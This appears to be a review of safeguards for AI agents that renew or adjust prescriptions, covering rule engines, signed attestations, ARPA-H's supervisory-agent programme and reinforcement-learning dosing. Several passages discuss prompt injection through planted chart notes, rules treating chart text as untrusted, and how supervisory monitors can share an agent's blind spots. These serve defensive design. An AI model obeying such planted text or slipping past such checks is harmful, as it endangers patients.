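The policy uses age on the last day of supply because a woman of 58 kg who turns 80 next week would otherwise get a month of tablets at a dose that is right for her for only a few days.

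The second patient is 81, weighs 72 kg and has no creatinine result on file. He meets one criterion and may meet another. His dose would be 5 mg at a creatinine of 1.4 and 2.5 mg at 1.5. The agent escalates on line 5 and tells the clinician that a blood test will determine the dose.

The third patient is 70, weighs 72 kg and also has no creatinine result. This patient can meet at most one criterion, so the label dose is 5 mg whatever the test shows. A policy with only the label's dosing rule would allow the renewal, but Utah's proposal requires laboratory values on file, so line 6 blocks the release and sends the case to a clinician.

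The third patient's test is useful for more than choosing between two doses, because it could reveal kidneys so damaged that a physician would reconsider the drug altogether. But interrupting treatment exposes him to clots. Utah already has a partial remedy, which lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a drug like this without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A policy could direct him to a pharmacist for this refill while he waits for the test.

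### Languages for writing the rules

Researchers began turning guidelines into code long before language models. Arden Syntax, which dates from around 1990, expresses a clinical rule as a small program. Xie and Du (2026) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* that Arden Syntax lacked support for shared data models. A rule that looked up creatinine in one hospital's database therefore needed rewriting for the next hospital.

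Clinical Quality Language, the current standard, largely fixes this. Authors write rules in a human-readable form, and a compiler converts them into a machine format that runs on standardised patient records. *PathWISE* (2026) describes how hospital record systems can call such rules at set points in a clinician's work. US health agencies also use the language to measure the quality of care.

Writing the rules remains slow. *PathWISE* cites one project in which clinical experts had to help write 296 rules. Clinical Quality Language is designed to answer questions about patients, such as whether a patient meets two of the three criteria, so stopping an agent from sending an order takes a further layer that decides whether to authorise the action. Two papers from 2026 sketch what that layer might contain.

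Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, argue that AI developers lack a shared discipline for writing down what an agent may do. One of their examples is a specification for an agent that suggests doses to clinicians. It has four main requirements:

- Every dose recommendation cites an approved pharmacology source, in a version from the last quarter of 2025 or later.
- Information about one patient never appears in a clinician's session about another.
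- The system checks each recommendation against the patient's allergies and current drugs. If it finds a conflict, it blocks the recommendation and logs the case as high severity.
- These protections hold even if someone has planted instructions to the AI in the patient's notes.

The specification also names its owner, a clinical safety committee. The medical director and the head of information security must approve changes to it. The operator keeps the audit records for seven years.

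The provisions on ownership are the most useful part because they settle who is responsible when a rule is wrong. The specification's medical content is thin, with no dose limits, units or maximum ages, and no instruction for patients whose allergies are unrecorded. A citation proves only that a source exists, and the recommended dose could still differ from the one in the source. Kumar and Jha present the syntax as an illustration. Their prototype, still in development, is for agents that manage data warehouses, and they have not yet published test results.

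*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) gives an example rule in Cedar, an existing language for access permissions. The rule permits an agent to prescribe only if an interaction check came back clear, the prescriber's federal drug licence is valid and the patient is at least 18. If the drug is a controlled substance, the licence must also cover its category. If the patient has transferred from another provider, the agent must already have completed an authorised release of the old records. Any other request is denied by default.

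Each fact arrives in a signed statement from an independent source, with an expiry time. If a required statement is missing or has expired, the system rejects the request before applying the rule. This is safe and simple, but the second and third apixaban patients both get rejected because they lack a creatinine result, although only one of them has an uncertain dose.

The Cedar rule has no condition on the dose. An order for ten times the right amount would pass unless the interaction service checked the dose. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his system enforces whatever policy it receives and cannot check whether that policy is correct.

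### When two rules disagree

The simplest way to resolve a conflict between rules is to let prohibitions take precedence, as in Cedar, where one matching "forbid" rule overrides any number of "permit" rules. For numerical limits, the equivalent is to apply the strictest limit. A prohibition also takes precedence in the third apixaban patient's case, where the label's dosing rule would allow the renewal but Utah's laboratory rule stops it.

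This works badly when a low dose is also dangerous. For example, a woman of 80 weighs 58 kg, has atrial fibrillation and had a clot in her lung two months ago. The atrial fibrillation rule gives 2.5 mg twice daily. The clot rule gives 5 mg twice daily, because the label's reduction for age and weight does not apply to clot treatment. Choosing the lower dose could leave the clot undertreated. Kumar and Jha suggest that rules from different authors should normally all apply together, with named exceptions where that would be unsound. They also suggest that a compiler should detect contradictions before anyone deploys the rules. The sensible exception for this woman is to escalate, so line 1 of the example policy requires atrial fibrillation "alone".

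Xie and Du show how such a check can work. They converted 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, into logical rules. A program called a solver then took the rules in pairs and looked for any possible patient who would meet the conditions of both while the rules gave opposite instructions. It found three kinds of conflict:

- In 37 pairs, the rules covered exactly the same patients. For people on dialysis, for instance, one guideline continued the drug and another stopped it.
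- In 115 pairs, one rule covered a subgroup of the other's patients. One rule advised avoiding metformin below a certain level of kidney function, for example, while another prohibited it below a lower level.
- In 2,442 pairs, the rules covered different groups that overlap. One recommended an SGLT2 inhibitor for diabetes with kidney disease, while another prohibited it in patients with symptoms of low blood pressure.

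The overlapping groups account for 94% of these conflicts by the paper's counts, although its summary gives 90.6%. Either way, most of the conflicts appear only in patients with more than one condition, so testing a policy one disease at a time will miss them.

The total overstates the problem because it counts pairs of rules, not patients. Many of these pairs are also ordinary contraindications, and "prohibitions win" resolves those well enough for an agent deciding whether to prescribe. A clinician should still decide how else to protect the patient's kidneys.

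### Using language models to translate guidelines

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several groups have tried using language models. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 convert guidelines for pancreatic and lung cancer into rules. The guidelines came from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. The model listed the medical terms, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. It handled the structure of the text well. For example, it correctly turned "weight loss and any of the following" into a condition requiring at least one of seven symptoms.

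Three clinicians compared each rule with its source and judged most of them correct. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". On 20 invented patients, the rules scored 82.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and unwarranted recommendations.

Xie and Du used a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and a stricter test. An expert found that 80.1% of 565 rules matched the original exactly. Of the 111 errors they classified, 63 involved conditions that appeared only in the surrounding text, such as a section heading. This kind of error would be serious for apixaban because the two-of-three rule appears under a heading about atrial fibrillation. A translation that omitted the heading would halve the dose for elderly patients with new clots.

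Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a dosing policy is short enough for people to check every line. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 help draft the rule code for their guidelines. They then audited the code, ran test cases, reviewed it by hand and froze it before the experiment.

The experiment also tested whether a language model could follow the guideline text directly, without first translating it into rules. Given identical facts about lung cancer patients, the rule program chose the same treatment scenario as the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for a language model with the guideline's entry rules in its prompt. When the model reasoned step by step, it picked the right broad group as often as the program did (94.2%) but still missed finer distinctions. All the language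 models compared with the program had only seven or eight billion parameters, so the gap may be much narrower for the best current models.

In the same study, the rule program matched the clinicians' scenario in 67.0% of cases when it received well-structured facts, but the same rules matched in only 24.7% when given a free-text summary and a cancer stage predicted by the language model. This result probably applies whichever language model is used. In the apixaban policy, the equivalent change in input would be replacing a dated creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL with a note that reads "kidneys fine".

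### Where written rules fall short

Even careful authors may find that the guidance is inconsistent or incomplete. Xie and Du cite a review of guidelines on preventing heart disease, in which only 44 of 124 groups of related recommendations were consistent.

The Australian label for apixaban prohibits the drug when kidney function is below 25 mL/min, but the US label does not list this limit among its contraindications. For example, a woman of 85 who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL is below the US creatinine threshold but meets the age and weight criteria, so her US dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. The standard Cockcroft-Gault formula puts her kidney function at about 23 mL/min, so in Australia she should not take apixaban at all. A company selling one agent in both countries needs either two policies or a single policy that follows the stricter label, which would keep some American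 patients from getting a drug that the US label allows.

Vague words cause a different problem, because a program needs one definition and clinicians use several. Suppose a policy allows renewal when kidney function is "stable" and defines this as a creatinine within 20% of the previous result. A patient whose results are 1.0, 1.15, 1.3 and 1.5 mg/dL passes every time, although the level has risen by 50%. Comparing each result with the first one would catch this, but it might also flag a patient who had one unusually low result years ago. Neither definition covers everything a doctor means by "stable". Kumar and Jha add that a term should mean the same thing in every system that uses it. Otherwise, a rule that is safe in one hospital can mean something different in another.

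Rules also go out of date. In April 2025, FDA revised the apixaban label's sections on dosing in children, drug interactions and ways of giving the drug, and a drug repackager's copy dated 29 August still lists those as the latest major changes (RemedyRepack, 2025). FDA's database stores labels in a structured format, so software could check revision dates every day and alert the policy's owner when a label changes. The owner then has to decide whether the agent may keep renewing prescriptions while someone reads the changes. The agent should stop if there is a new contraindication, but suspending every renewal over a minor edit would interrupt treatment for no benefit.

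Policies should have version numbers, and the system should record which version and clause produced each decision. If a threshold later proves wrong, the operator can use these records to find every patient whose renewal depended on it, instead of reviewing all patients.

### The cost of escalating everything else

Supporters of written rules reasonably reply that a policy only has to be right about the cases in which it lets the agent act, since clinicians can handle the rest. A narrow policy that denies by default can therefore be safe even when the guidance behind it is incomplete.

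The reply depends on the system recognising that a case is outside the policy. If nobody recorded the clot in the lung, the patient looks like an ordinary case of atrial fibrillation and the agent renews the prescription. Adding rules helps with a missing fact only if one of them makes the agent ask about it.

Escalation also adds to physicians' work, and Utah's figures help to estimate how much of it is unnecessary. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the agent escalated 28% of cases in the first five months, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious. The state's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system. The caution adds little work for now because physicians review every renewal anyway, but it will matter more if the agent begins to act alone.

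Each new safeguard can turn away more suitable patients. If a policy has ten preconditions and each one fails or lacks data for 5% of suitable patients, independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, will meet all ten. The real figure would probably be higher, because the same patients tend to be missing several facts. But those patients often have no regular doctor, and so have the most to gain from a renewal agent. A strict rule about laboratory results will turn them away most often, and they may have no clinician to order the test.

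## Separating the language model from the dosing decision

A developer can put the apixaban policy in a language model's prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers, and tell the model to obey it, or run the policy as a separate program between the model and the pharmacy. Agents built in these two ways might behave identically for months, but when the model eventually makes a mistake, only the separate program can stop the order.

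### Why a rule in the prompt is only an instruction

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, choosing each piece by how likely it is to follow the text before it. A rule in the prompt makes a forbidden order less likely but not impossible. If the model has access to the ordering system, any order it writes takes effect.

Other text the model reads can also affect whether it follows the rule. A note in the patient's chart might include "cardiology has approved all further increases", which could be a real decision, a remark about another drug or text planted by an outsider. Kumar and Jha therefore treat all free text in the chart as untrusted in their sample dosing specification.

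Better prompting has limited benefit. In the lung cancer experiment by Lu and colleagues, a rule program did better than a model with the guideline's rules in its prompt. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt lowered the model's agreement with clinicians' plans from almost 60% to 35.4%. The gap was widest for cancers that had spread, where the best prompt reached 52.1% agreement and the program 86.8%. These were small models, but even a model that follows a rule 99.9% of the time breaks it about 1,000 times in a million orders, and nobody can tell in advance which ones.

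The program, like the drug library in an infusion pump, protects patients only if nothing can bypass it, so the agent must not be able to phone the pharmacy or use a clinician's login.

### One dose increase, step by step

Suppose the woman on 20 mg of lisinopril now has an agent that may raise her dose. Her policy uses the illustrative limits from the previous section: at most 40 mg a day, at most 10 mg per step, and at most 20 mg of total increase since a clinician last reviewed her. It also requires a four-week wait between steps, recent blood tests, and a recorded "no" for use of anti-inflammatory painkillers.

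The language model talks to the patient first. It asks about dizziness, cough, missed tablets and other medicines. Unlike a fixed questionnaire, it can rephrase a question she has misunderstood.

Next, the model turns the conversation and her records into facts that a program can read:

| Fact | Value | Source | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper blood pressure, 12 readings | average 152 mmHg | home cuff | last 14 days |
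| Potassium | 4.6 mmol/L | laboratory | 3 weeks ago |
| Creatinine | 0.9 mg/dL | laboratory | 3 weeks ago |
| Current dose | 20 mg a day | prescription record | 5 months ago |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | no | patient | today |

The model should copy facts and leave any arithmetic to the program, including averaging the 12 readings. Lu and colleagues tested this approach on cancer staging, where fixed rules turn a few findings into a stage. One model got the exact stage right in 8.1% of cases when it worked out the stage itself, and in 26.9% when it only extracted the findings and a program applied the rules.

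Extraction also needs a way to report failure. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026), a test of AI answers about over-the-counter drugs, includes a simple rule-based checker that returns different results when it cannot parse the question, when a fact such as the tablet strength is missing, and when it has no rule for the drug. An agent needs the same distinctions because it has to respond to each failure differently. It can repeat a question or ask for the tablet strength, but if it has no rule for the drug, it has to refer the case to a clinician.

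The rule engine then applies the policy. An increase to 30 mg stays below the 40 mg maximum, the step is exactly 10 mg, the last change was five months ago and the blood tests are recent. The engine approves one order, 30 mg once daily for this patient, and records which clauses it applied.

An order can still change after it is approved. For example, a model that fills in the order form could enter a different dose or frequency from the one approved. The ordering system should therefore check the order again by comparing each field with the approval, and reject the order if any field differs. It should also be the only component that holds the credentials for sending prescriptions.

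The language model could also make a mistake when explaining the change to the patient. If it writes "add the new 30 mg tablet", she may keep taking her old 20 mg dose as well, for a total of 50 mg a day. It is safer for a program to use the approved order to write the sentence that states the dose, and for the system to cancel the old prescription. The model can then answer her questions.

Finally, the system logs the conversation, the extracted facts with their sources, the policy version, the approval and the order. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes an agent called Decision2Care that also records what evidence it had at each stage and the probability it gave each option. Clinicians could use this record to review a missed diagnosis step by step, as hospitals do in their regular meetings about deaths and complications. The paper tested the agent only on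 past cases, so its results don't show whether clinicians would use such a record or change their decisions because of it.

### Signed attestations

In the process above, the rule engine has to rely on a table that the language model filled in. Salfeld-Nebgen, whose Cedar prescribing rule appeared in the previous section, proposes a way to avoid this for any fact an institution can vouch for.

The agent first sends its proposed action to a central program, the hub. The hub returns a random identifier for this one request and a list of the required facts. For a prescription, the agent then contacts three independent sources: the patient record system, a drug interaction checker and the register of federal drug licences. Each source checks its own fact and returns a signed statement, called an attestation.

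The signature is a code that the source computes with a secret key. The hub can verify the signature with a matching public key but cannot produce one. The signature covers the answer, the source's name, the request's identifier and an expiry time, so changing any of these makes it invalid. The agent cannot forge an interaction check because it lacks the secret key, and it cannot reuse last month's check because that check has a different request identifier.

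The hub verifies every statement, applies the prescribing rule, and either sends the order itself or gives the agent a permit for that order alone. It adds the decision to a log in which each entry depends mathematically on the earlier ones, so altering an old entry invalidates all the later ones. If the dose requires a calculation, the agent can run approved code and submit a proof that this exact code produced the result.

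For the lisinopril increase, the laboratory could sign the potassium and creatinine results, and the record system could sign the current prescription. Readings from a connected blood pressure cuff could also be signed, although the signature would not prove who was wearing the cuff. No institution can confirm whether the patient bought ibuprofen at a supermarket.

Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that a signature proves who made a statement, not that the statement is true. He adds that a fact can change between the check and the order, and that collecting several attestations may take too long for routine actions. A short expiry time also doesn't ensure that the underlying data are recent. A record system could issue an accurate attestation, valid for five minutes, that the patient's latest creatinine was 0.9 mg/dL, even if the test is three years old. A policy therefore has to limit both the age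 of the attestation and the age of the test.

### The insulin trial and what followed

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) reports a small randomised trial in which Amazon's Alexa, on a smart speaker, talked to patients with type 2 diabetes while a rule-based program set their basal insulin dose. Basal insulin is long-acting, and patients adjust the dose until their fasting glucose reaches a target. The trial ran at four Stanford primary care clinics from March 2021 to December 2022.

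Each patient's clinician chose the starting dose, the glucose target and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then spoke to the device for about two minutes a day, reporting glucose levels and insulin use, and got an updated dose. Patients in the comparison group received usual care and a speaker that reminded them to fill in an online log. The researchers followed 32 patients, 16 in each group, for eight weeks.

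| Outcome | Voice assistant | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median time to optimal dose | 15 days | more than 56 days |
| Patients who reached the glucose target | 81% | 25% |
| Average change in fasting glucose | −45.9 mg/dL | +23.0 mg/dL |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of non-severe low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The number of dose adjustments probably explains most of the benefit. Patients in usual care saw a diabetes clinician 1.3 times on average, so they had few chances to change their dose. Nayak and colleagues did not compare the assistant with an app that used the same rules, so the trial cannot show whether the voice interface itself helped.

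The usual-care group also got worse, which may have exaggerated the difference. Reported adherence was 83% with the assistant and 50% without it, but a patient who took the insulin and forgot to log it would count as non-adherent. Almost all the data came from the patients, who knew which group they were in.

The trial was too small to establish safety. None of its 16 patients had severe low blood sugar in eight weeks, but the true risk over that period could still be as high as about one in six.

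Other randomised trials of insulin software tested different designs. *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (epocrates, 2025) summarises a trial with 149 hospital patients, in which an AI system was not inferior to senior endocrinologists. The system advised clinicians instead of talking to patients at home. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review, describes a trial of a calculator that adapted mealtime doses to each person with type 1 diabetes. It did no better than an ordinary calculator among the 33 participants analysed, and participants accepted its recommendations less often (78.7% against 93.5%).

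Sharif Vakili, one of the Stanford researchers, now runs UpDoc, a company founded three months after the trial ended, according to DHInsights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026). In June 2026 UpDoc announced FDA clearance for an insulin product. The company describes the product as the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models, according to *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), a note from the law firm McGuireWoods.

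FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the product shows the same division of work as in the trial. The cloud software has a "Conversation Service", which deals with the patient, and a separate "Clinical Service". The software computes the insulin instructions from the clinician's plan, which covers the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment rules, the glucose targets and what to do about low or high readings.

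The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". FDA relied on usability studies, software documentation and the product's similarity to an older insulin system. The summary does not report how often the conversation software records a wrong number. FDA also approved in advance a list of changes that UpDoc may make, as long as the dosing logic remains deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. For example, UpDoc could raise the maximum dose that clinicians can set, or redefine "hypoglycemia symptoms". A program with a new definition is still deterministic, but it may give a patient a different dose than it would have under the old definition.

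Insulin also lacks one of the safeguards in the lisinopril example. A patient with insulin in the refrigerator can change the dose immediately. There is no pharmacy order for a program to block, so the last check has to come before the message is sent to the patient.

### The ADVOCATE programme

ARPA-H wants to extend this approach from insulin to heart failure, where an agent has to adjust several drugs at once. It opened ADVOCATE to proposals in January 2026 and announced six awards in September, committing up to $33.7 million in the first year of a $62.7 million programme. Three teams are building agents for patients, one is building a supervisory agent (a separate AI system that checks a clinical agent's actions), and two health organisations will test the results.

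ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), the call for proposals, sets out a schedule of 39 months:

- In month 9, evaluators begin testing prototypes on synthetic patients. ARPA-H may drop teams at month 12.
- In month 21, they begin comparing the agents with cardiologists, using real people or simulated patients. ARPA-H chooses which teams continue at month 24.
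- In the last 15 months, health systems randomise patients with heart failure or a past heart attack to the agent or usual care, and track hospital admissions, deaths and serious adverse events.

Counting from September 2026, the programme would end around December 2029. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will run the independent evaluations.

The teams building patient agents must submit an application for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their awards. Before that, they can test an unauthorised device on patients under an FDA investigational device exemption. The supervisory agent would instead seek qualification as a "medical device development tool", an instrument that FDA accepts for evaluating other devices. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, says that FDA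 cannot authorise an "AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure.

ARPA-H's error targets look lenient for such drugs. The agency wants a serious error rate below 5% in the first year and below 3% in the second. It is unclear from the targets whether the rate applies to each action, conversation or patient. If it applied to each dose adjustment and errors were independent, a patient with 12 adjustments would have about a 31% chance of at least one serious error at a 3% rate. The FDA may well require a lower rate, but ARPA-H could advance a team to the randomised studies with a rate close to 3%.

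### Three designs for a heart failure agent

Atman Health says that its language model only interprets records and talks to patients, while a deterministic engine makes every clinical decision. The company counts more than 9,000 clinical criteria, 9,600 drug-condition pairings, and 6,900 titration profiles in the engine. The engine checks for reasons to exclude a drug before proposing it, and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. The company plans to apply for the investigational exemption at month 12, and in November Atman Health (2026) repeated its aim of filing for authorisation within 24 months.

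These figures come from the company's own announcements and describe the engine's size, not its accuracy. A large rule set is also hard to check for contradictions. If all 9,000 criteria could interact, there would be about 40 million pairs to compare. In the Chinese guidelines described in the previous section, most conflicts appeared only in patients with several conditions.

The rules seem to have a different role in UpDoc's design for ADVOCATE. According to ARPA-H, a rules system built by clinicians checks every action the agent proposes against approved protocols before the agent carries it out. HIT Consultant's *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) names Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA as supporting partners.

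An engine that chooses the dose needs a rule for every situation in which the agent acts. Rules that only check the doses a language model proposes can be shorter, and the model can consider details that no rule covers. But these rules would let through a dose that meets them but is a poor choice for the patient. They would also miss a needed increase that the model never proposed, so developers would need a separate rule to detect patients who stay on a low dose for too long.

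Tempus AI, the third company, will add continuous monitoring to its patient app, Olivia, and deeper analysis when a patient's condition changes. Tempus says its agent will manage medications, among other things. ARPA-H's short description does not specify whether rules or a model would choose the dose.

Duke University will test the agents at five health systems and rural sites, and Kaiser Permanente will test them at 21 medical centres and more than 260 clinics. Kaiser plans to start in shadow mode, in which an agent makes decisions that nobody acts on. Manesh Patel, Duke's technical lead, describes AI in medicine so far as having "great promise but little proof" in Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI*.

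### Supervisory agents

ARPA-H wants the supervisory agent to replace the current practice of having clinicians approve an AI system's outputs before anyone acts on them. The supervisor would read the patient's messages and the clinical agent's outputs, estimate the risk and uncertainty, and either let an action proceed or send it to a clinician. The supervisor could also switch the clinical agent to a safe mode if its reasoning deteriorated. Warraich considers the supervisor the harder of the two agents to build. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fierce Healthcare that autonomous heart care "without clear physician oversight" raises serious concerns about patient safety.

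The supervisor that Stanford University is building has three stages, each requiring more computing than the last. An outlier filter looks for unusual behaviour, a set of rules screens for unsafe actions, and an AI auditing agent researches the case and explains its verdict on each claim. This is probably the only affordable way to monitor large numbers of conversations, because fully auditing every message would be slow and expensive. ARPA-H wants responses within one second by the end of the second year, so a long audit may have to delay an action or run after it.

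If each stage passes on only the cases it flags, later stages can't catch an error that the first one misses. An outlier filter used as the first stage would easily flag an order for 300 mg of lisinopril, but like a fixed dose limit, it could miss an ordinary 20 mg renewal for someone whose kidneys are failing.

A supervisor can also consist entirely of rules. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a separate layer of deterministic rules that gives no clinical advice of its own and should behave the same way at every hospital. So far it is a proof of concept on past hospital records, and the paper claims no safety benefit. A rule-based supervisor is easier to inspect, but it can miss dangers that the rule writers did not anticipate.

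A supervisor might meet one of ARPA-H's targets without catching any errors. The target is above 95% for the "ability to ascertain accuracy of clinical agent". If that means the share of correct verdicts, a supervisor that approved everything would score 97% when monitoring an agent with a 3% serious error rate. The evaluators need to report separately how many serious errors the supervisor catches and how many safe actions it stops.

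### Where the separation fails

A rule engine can apply a correct rule to a wrong fact. Suppose the woman says, "I stopped the ibuprofen when my knee got better, but I've been back on it since Sunday." If the model records "no" for painkillers, the engine approves 30 mg and the log shows a decision that complied with every rule. A reviewer could find the mistake only by reading the original conversation, so the system has to keep the conversation as well as the log.

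Errors of this kind may be more common than errors in the rules. In the cancer experiment, a program worked out the stage by fixed rules but got the exact stage right in only 26.9% of cases. Most of the remaining mistakes probably came from the findings a small model extracted.

An outdated record can defeat several dose limits at once. Suppose a hospital lowered a patient's lisinopril to 10 mg last week because her blood pressure had dropped, but the agent's record still shows 20 mg. According to the record, an increase to 30 mg is a 10 mg step five months after the last change. It is actually a 20 mg step after one week, which breaks two of the policy's limits. Only the maximum of 40 mg a day still works, because it does not depend on her current dose. Asking her to read the label on the bottle she is using would be an easy way to catch this error.

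Patients may also give false answers, for example because they fear losing a drug or want one they should not have. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside adversarial testing of Doctronic's renewal agent identified potential vulnerabilities. It responds that guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users and that hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. False answers cannot get around a hard stop that depends only on the drug's name, but they can get around a rule that depends on what the patient says about bleeding or painkillers.

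A supervisor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If the agent made serious errors in 3% of its actions and the supervisor caught 95% of them, 0.15% of actions would contain an uncaught serious error. This assumes the supervisor catches every kind of error equally well. If half of the errors came from stale records and the supervisor read the same records, it might catch almost none of those, and the rate would rise to about 1.6%, roughly ten times as high.

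ARPA-H recognises part of this problem and requires that the two agents be developed and trained separately, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", the tendency of a model to agree with what it reads. But it expects the teams to use patient data from the same health systems, and it does not fund new foundation models, the large general models that such agents run on. The agent and its supervisor could therefore share a data source and an underlying model.

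Giving the supervisor its own access to laboratory results, pharmacy records and the original conversation would help more than having it reread the agent's summary. Testers can also look for shared blind spots. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* suggests removing results from a chart to see which findings an agent relied on. A tester could delete the potassium result from a heart failure case, or replace it with a dangerously high one, and check whether the agent, the rule engine and the supervisor each respond.

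## Doses chosen by learned models

The apixaban policy and the Stanford insulin program both used dosing rules that people had written. With a learned policy, a model instead learns from data or simulation which dose to give for each patient state. Learned policies are most attractive when dozens of measurements affect the right dose and nobody knows how to combine them in a rule.

### How reinforcement learning sets a dose

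In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards actions that led to higher rewards. To use it for dosing, a developer has to define the patient information the program uses (the state), the doses it can choose (the actions) and the score for each result (the reward).

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, use reinforcement learning to dose insulin for type 1 diabetes. The state is a series of recent glucose readings and insulin doses, and the action is the pump's infusion rate. The reward comes from a risk formula that is zero at about 112 mg/dL and rises on both sides. A reading of 50 has the same risk score as a reading of about 250. This weighting of low against high blood sugar is a design choice, and a different weighting would produce a different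 policy.

The program tries to maximise the total reward over time:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. Later rewards matter for insulin because it acts slowly.

Developers can't let a program learn by trial and error on patients, so they train it on simulated patients or past medical records. Huang and colleagues used a simulator.

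### Average harm and individual patients

A single reward lets the program accept more harm in exchange for enough benefit. Developers can prevent this by stating the harm separately:

maximise expected benefit, subject to expected harm ≤ budget

Suppose the budget allows one severe episode of low blood sugar per 100 patients a month. Under the policy, 95% of patients have a monthly risk of 0.2%. The other 5% have failing kidneys, which clear insulin slowly, and their monthly risk is 16%. The average risk is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16%, or 0.99%, so the policy is within budget even though about one in six patients with failing kidneys has a severe episode in a given month.

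A separate budget for patients with kidney disease would fix this example, but the same problem could recur within that group. Also, a budget limits only the harm that developers estimate during training, which may differ from the harm in a real clinic.

A hard limit placed after the model applies to every order. Say the model proposes raising a patient's daily insulin from 14 units to 18, and the limit allows an increase of at most 2 units. The patient gets no more than 16. If her kidney function is below a set level, the limit can forbid any increase, however good the policy's average results are. (These numbers are illustrations, not recommendations.)

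When a model proposes a dose far above the limit, the decision should go to a clinician instead of the dose being automatically cut to the limit. If the model proposes 140 units and the limit is 16, its input is probably wrong, and giving 16 units would still mean acting on that input.

Huang and colleagues tested a more flexible safeguard. Their system predicts the patient's glucose after each candidate series of doses and rejects any series predicted to take it below 54 mg/dL. It then picks the remaining option with the highest expected reward, or switches to a simpler safety controller if none remains. Simulated adults spent 72.5% of the time in the healthy range, about 2.5% more than with the baseline model, without more severe highs or lows. But unlike a fixed cap on the dose, this safeguard depends on a learned prediction, so an error in the prediction can let a dangerous dose through.

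### Why past records are a poor test

The best-known early example of learned dosing is the AI Clinician, published in 2018. It used intensive care records to learn how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give people with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A central piece of evidence was that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors' doses happened to match those the model recommended.

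That comparison can mislead because doctors don't record all their reasons for choosing a dose. Two patients may have the same recorded blood pressure, but one has cold, mottled skin, so her doctor expects her to get worse and gives her more vasopressor. If such patients often die despite the higher dose, the records will link high doses to death even when the drug helped, and a model trained on them may learn to give too little. Patients whose doses matched the model's may also have been the straightforward cases.

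The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* identifies this unrecorded clinical judgment as a source of bias and concludes that most recommendations from such models are hypotheses to test.

Researchers usually estimate a new policy's results from old records by giving more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have done. Few patients in the records received the treatment that the policy would have given. If a policy makes ten dosing decisions per patient, and doctors agreed with each one 40% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a patient's whole treatment matches is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

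*Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (2024) describes a model that doses a sedative in intensive care. After weighting, the records of 2,531 patients carried about as much information as those of 3 patients would have, and the records of 274 patients at other sites carried as much as those of 8. According to the paper, this is too little data to evaluate the model's dosing policy with reasonable certainty.

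A terrible policy can score well. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (2022) gives the example of a sepsis policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat these patients, so their records hardly match the policy and get weights near zero. Most of the deaths therefore drop out of the calculation, and the policy appears to save lives.

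Newer training methods partly address this problem. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (2026) used conservative Q-learning, which reduces the tendency to overrate doses that the records poorly support. Its policy stays closer to what doctors have tried, so there are more data to judge it by. According to the paper, the method cannot remove bias from doctors' unrecorded reasons for their dosing decisions, and only a prospective trial could show the effect on patients.

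### Insulin titration with RL-DITR

*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes RL-DITR, a system that uses a learned policy to adjust injected insulin for hospital patients. The researchers trained and tested it on the past records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai, covering almost 120,000 days of treatment, and then tried it in a small trial.

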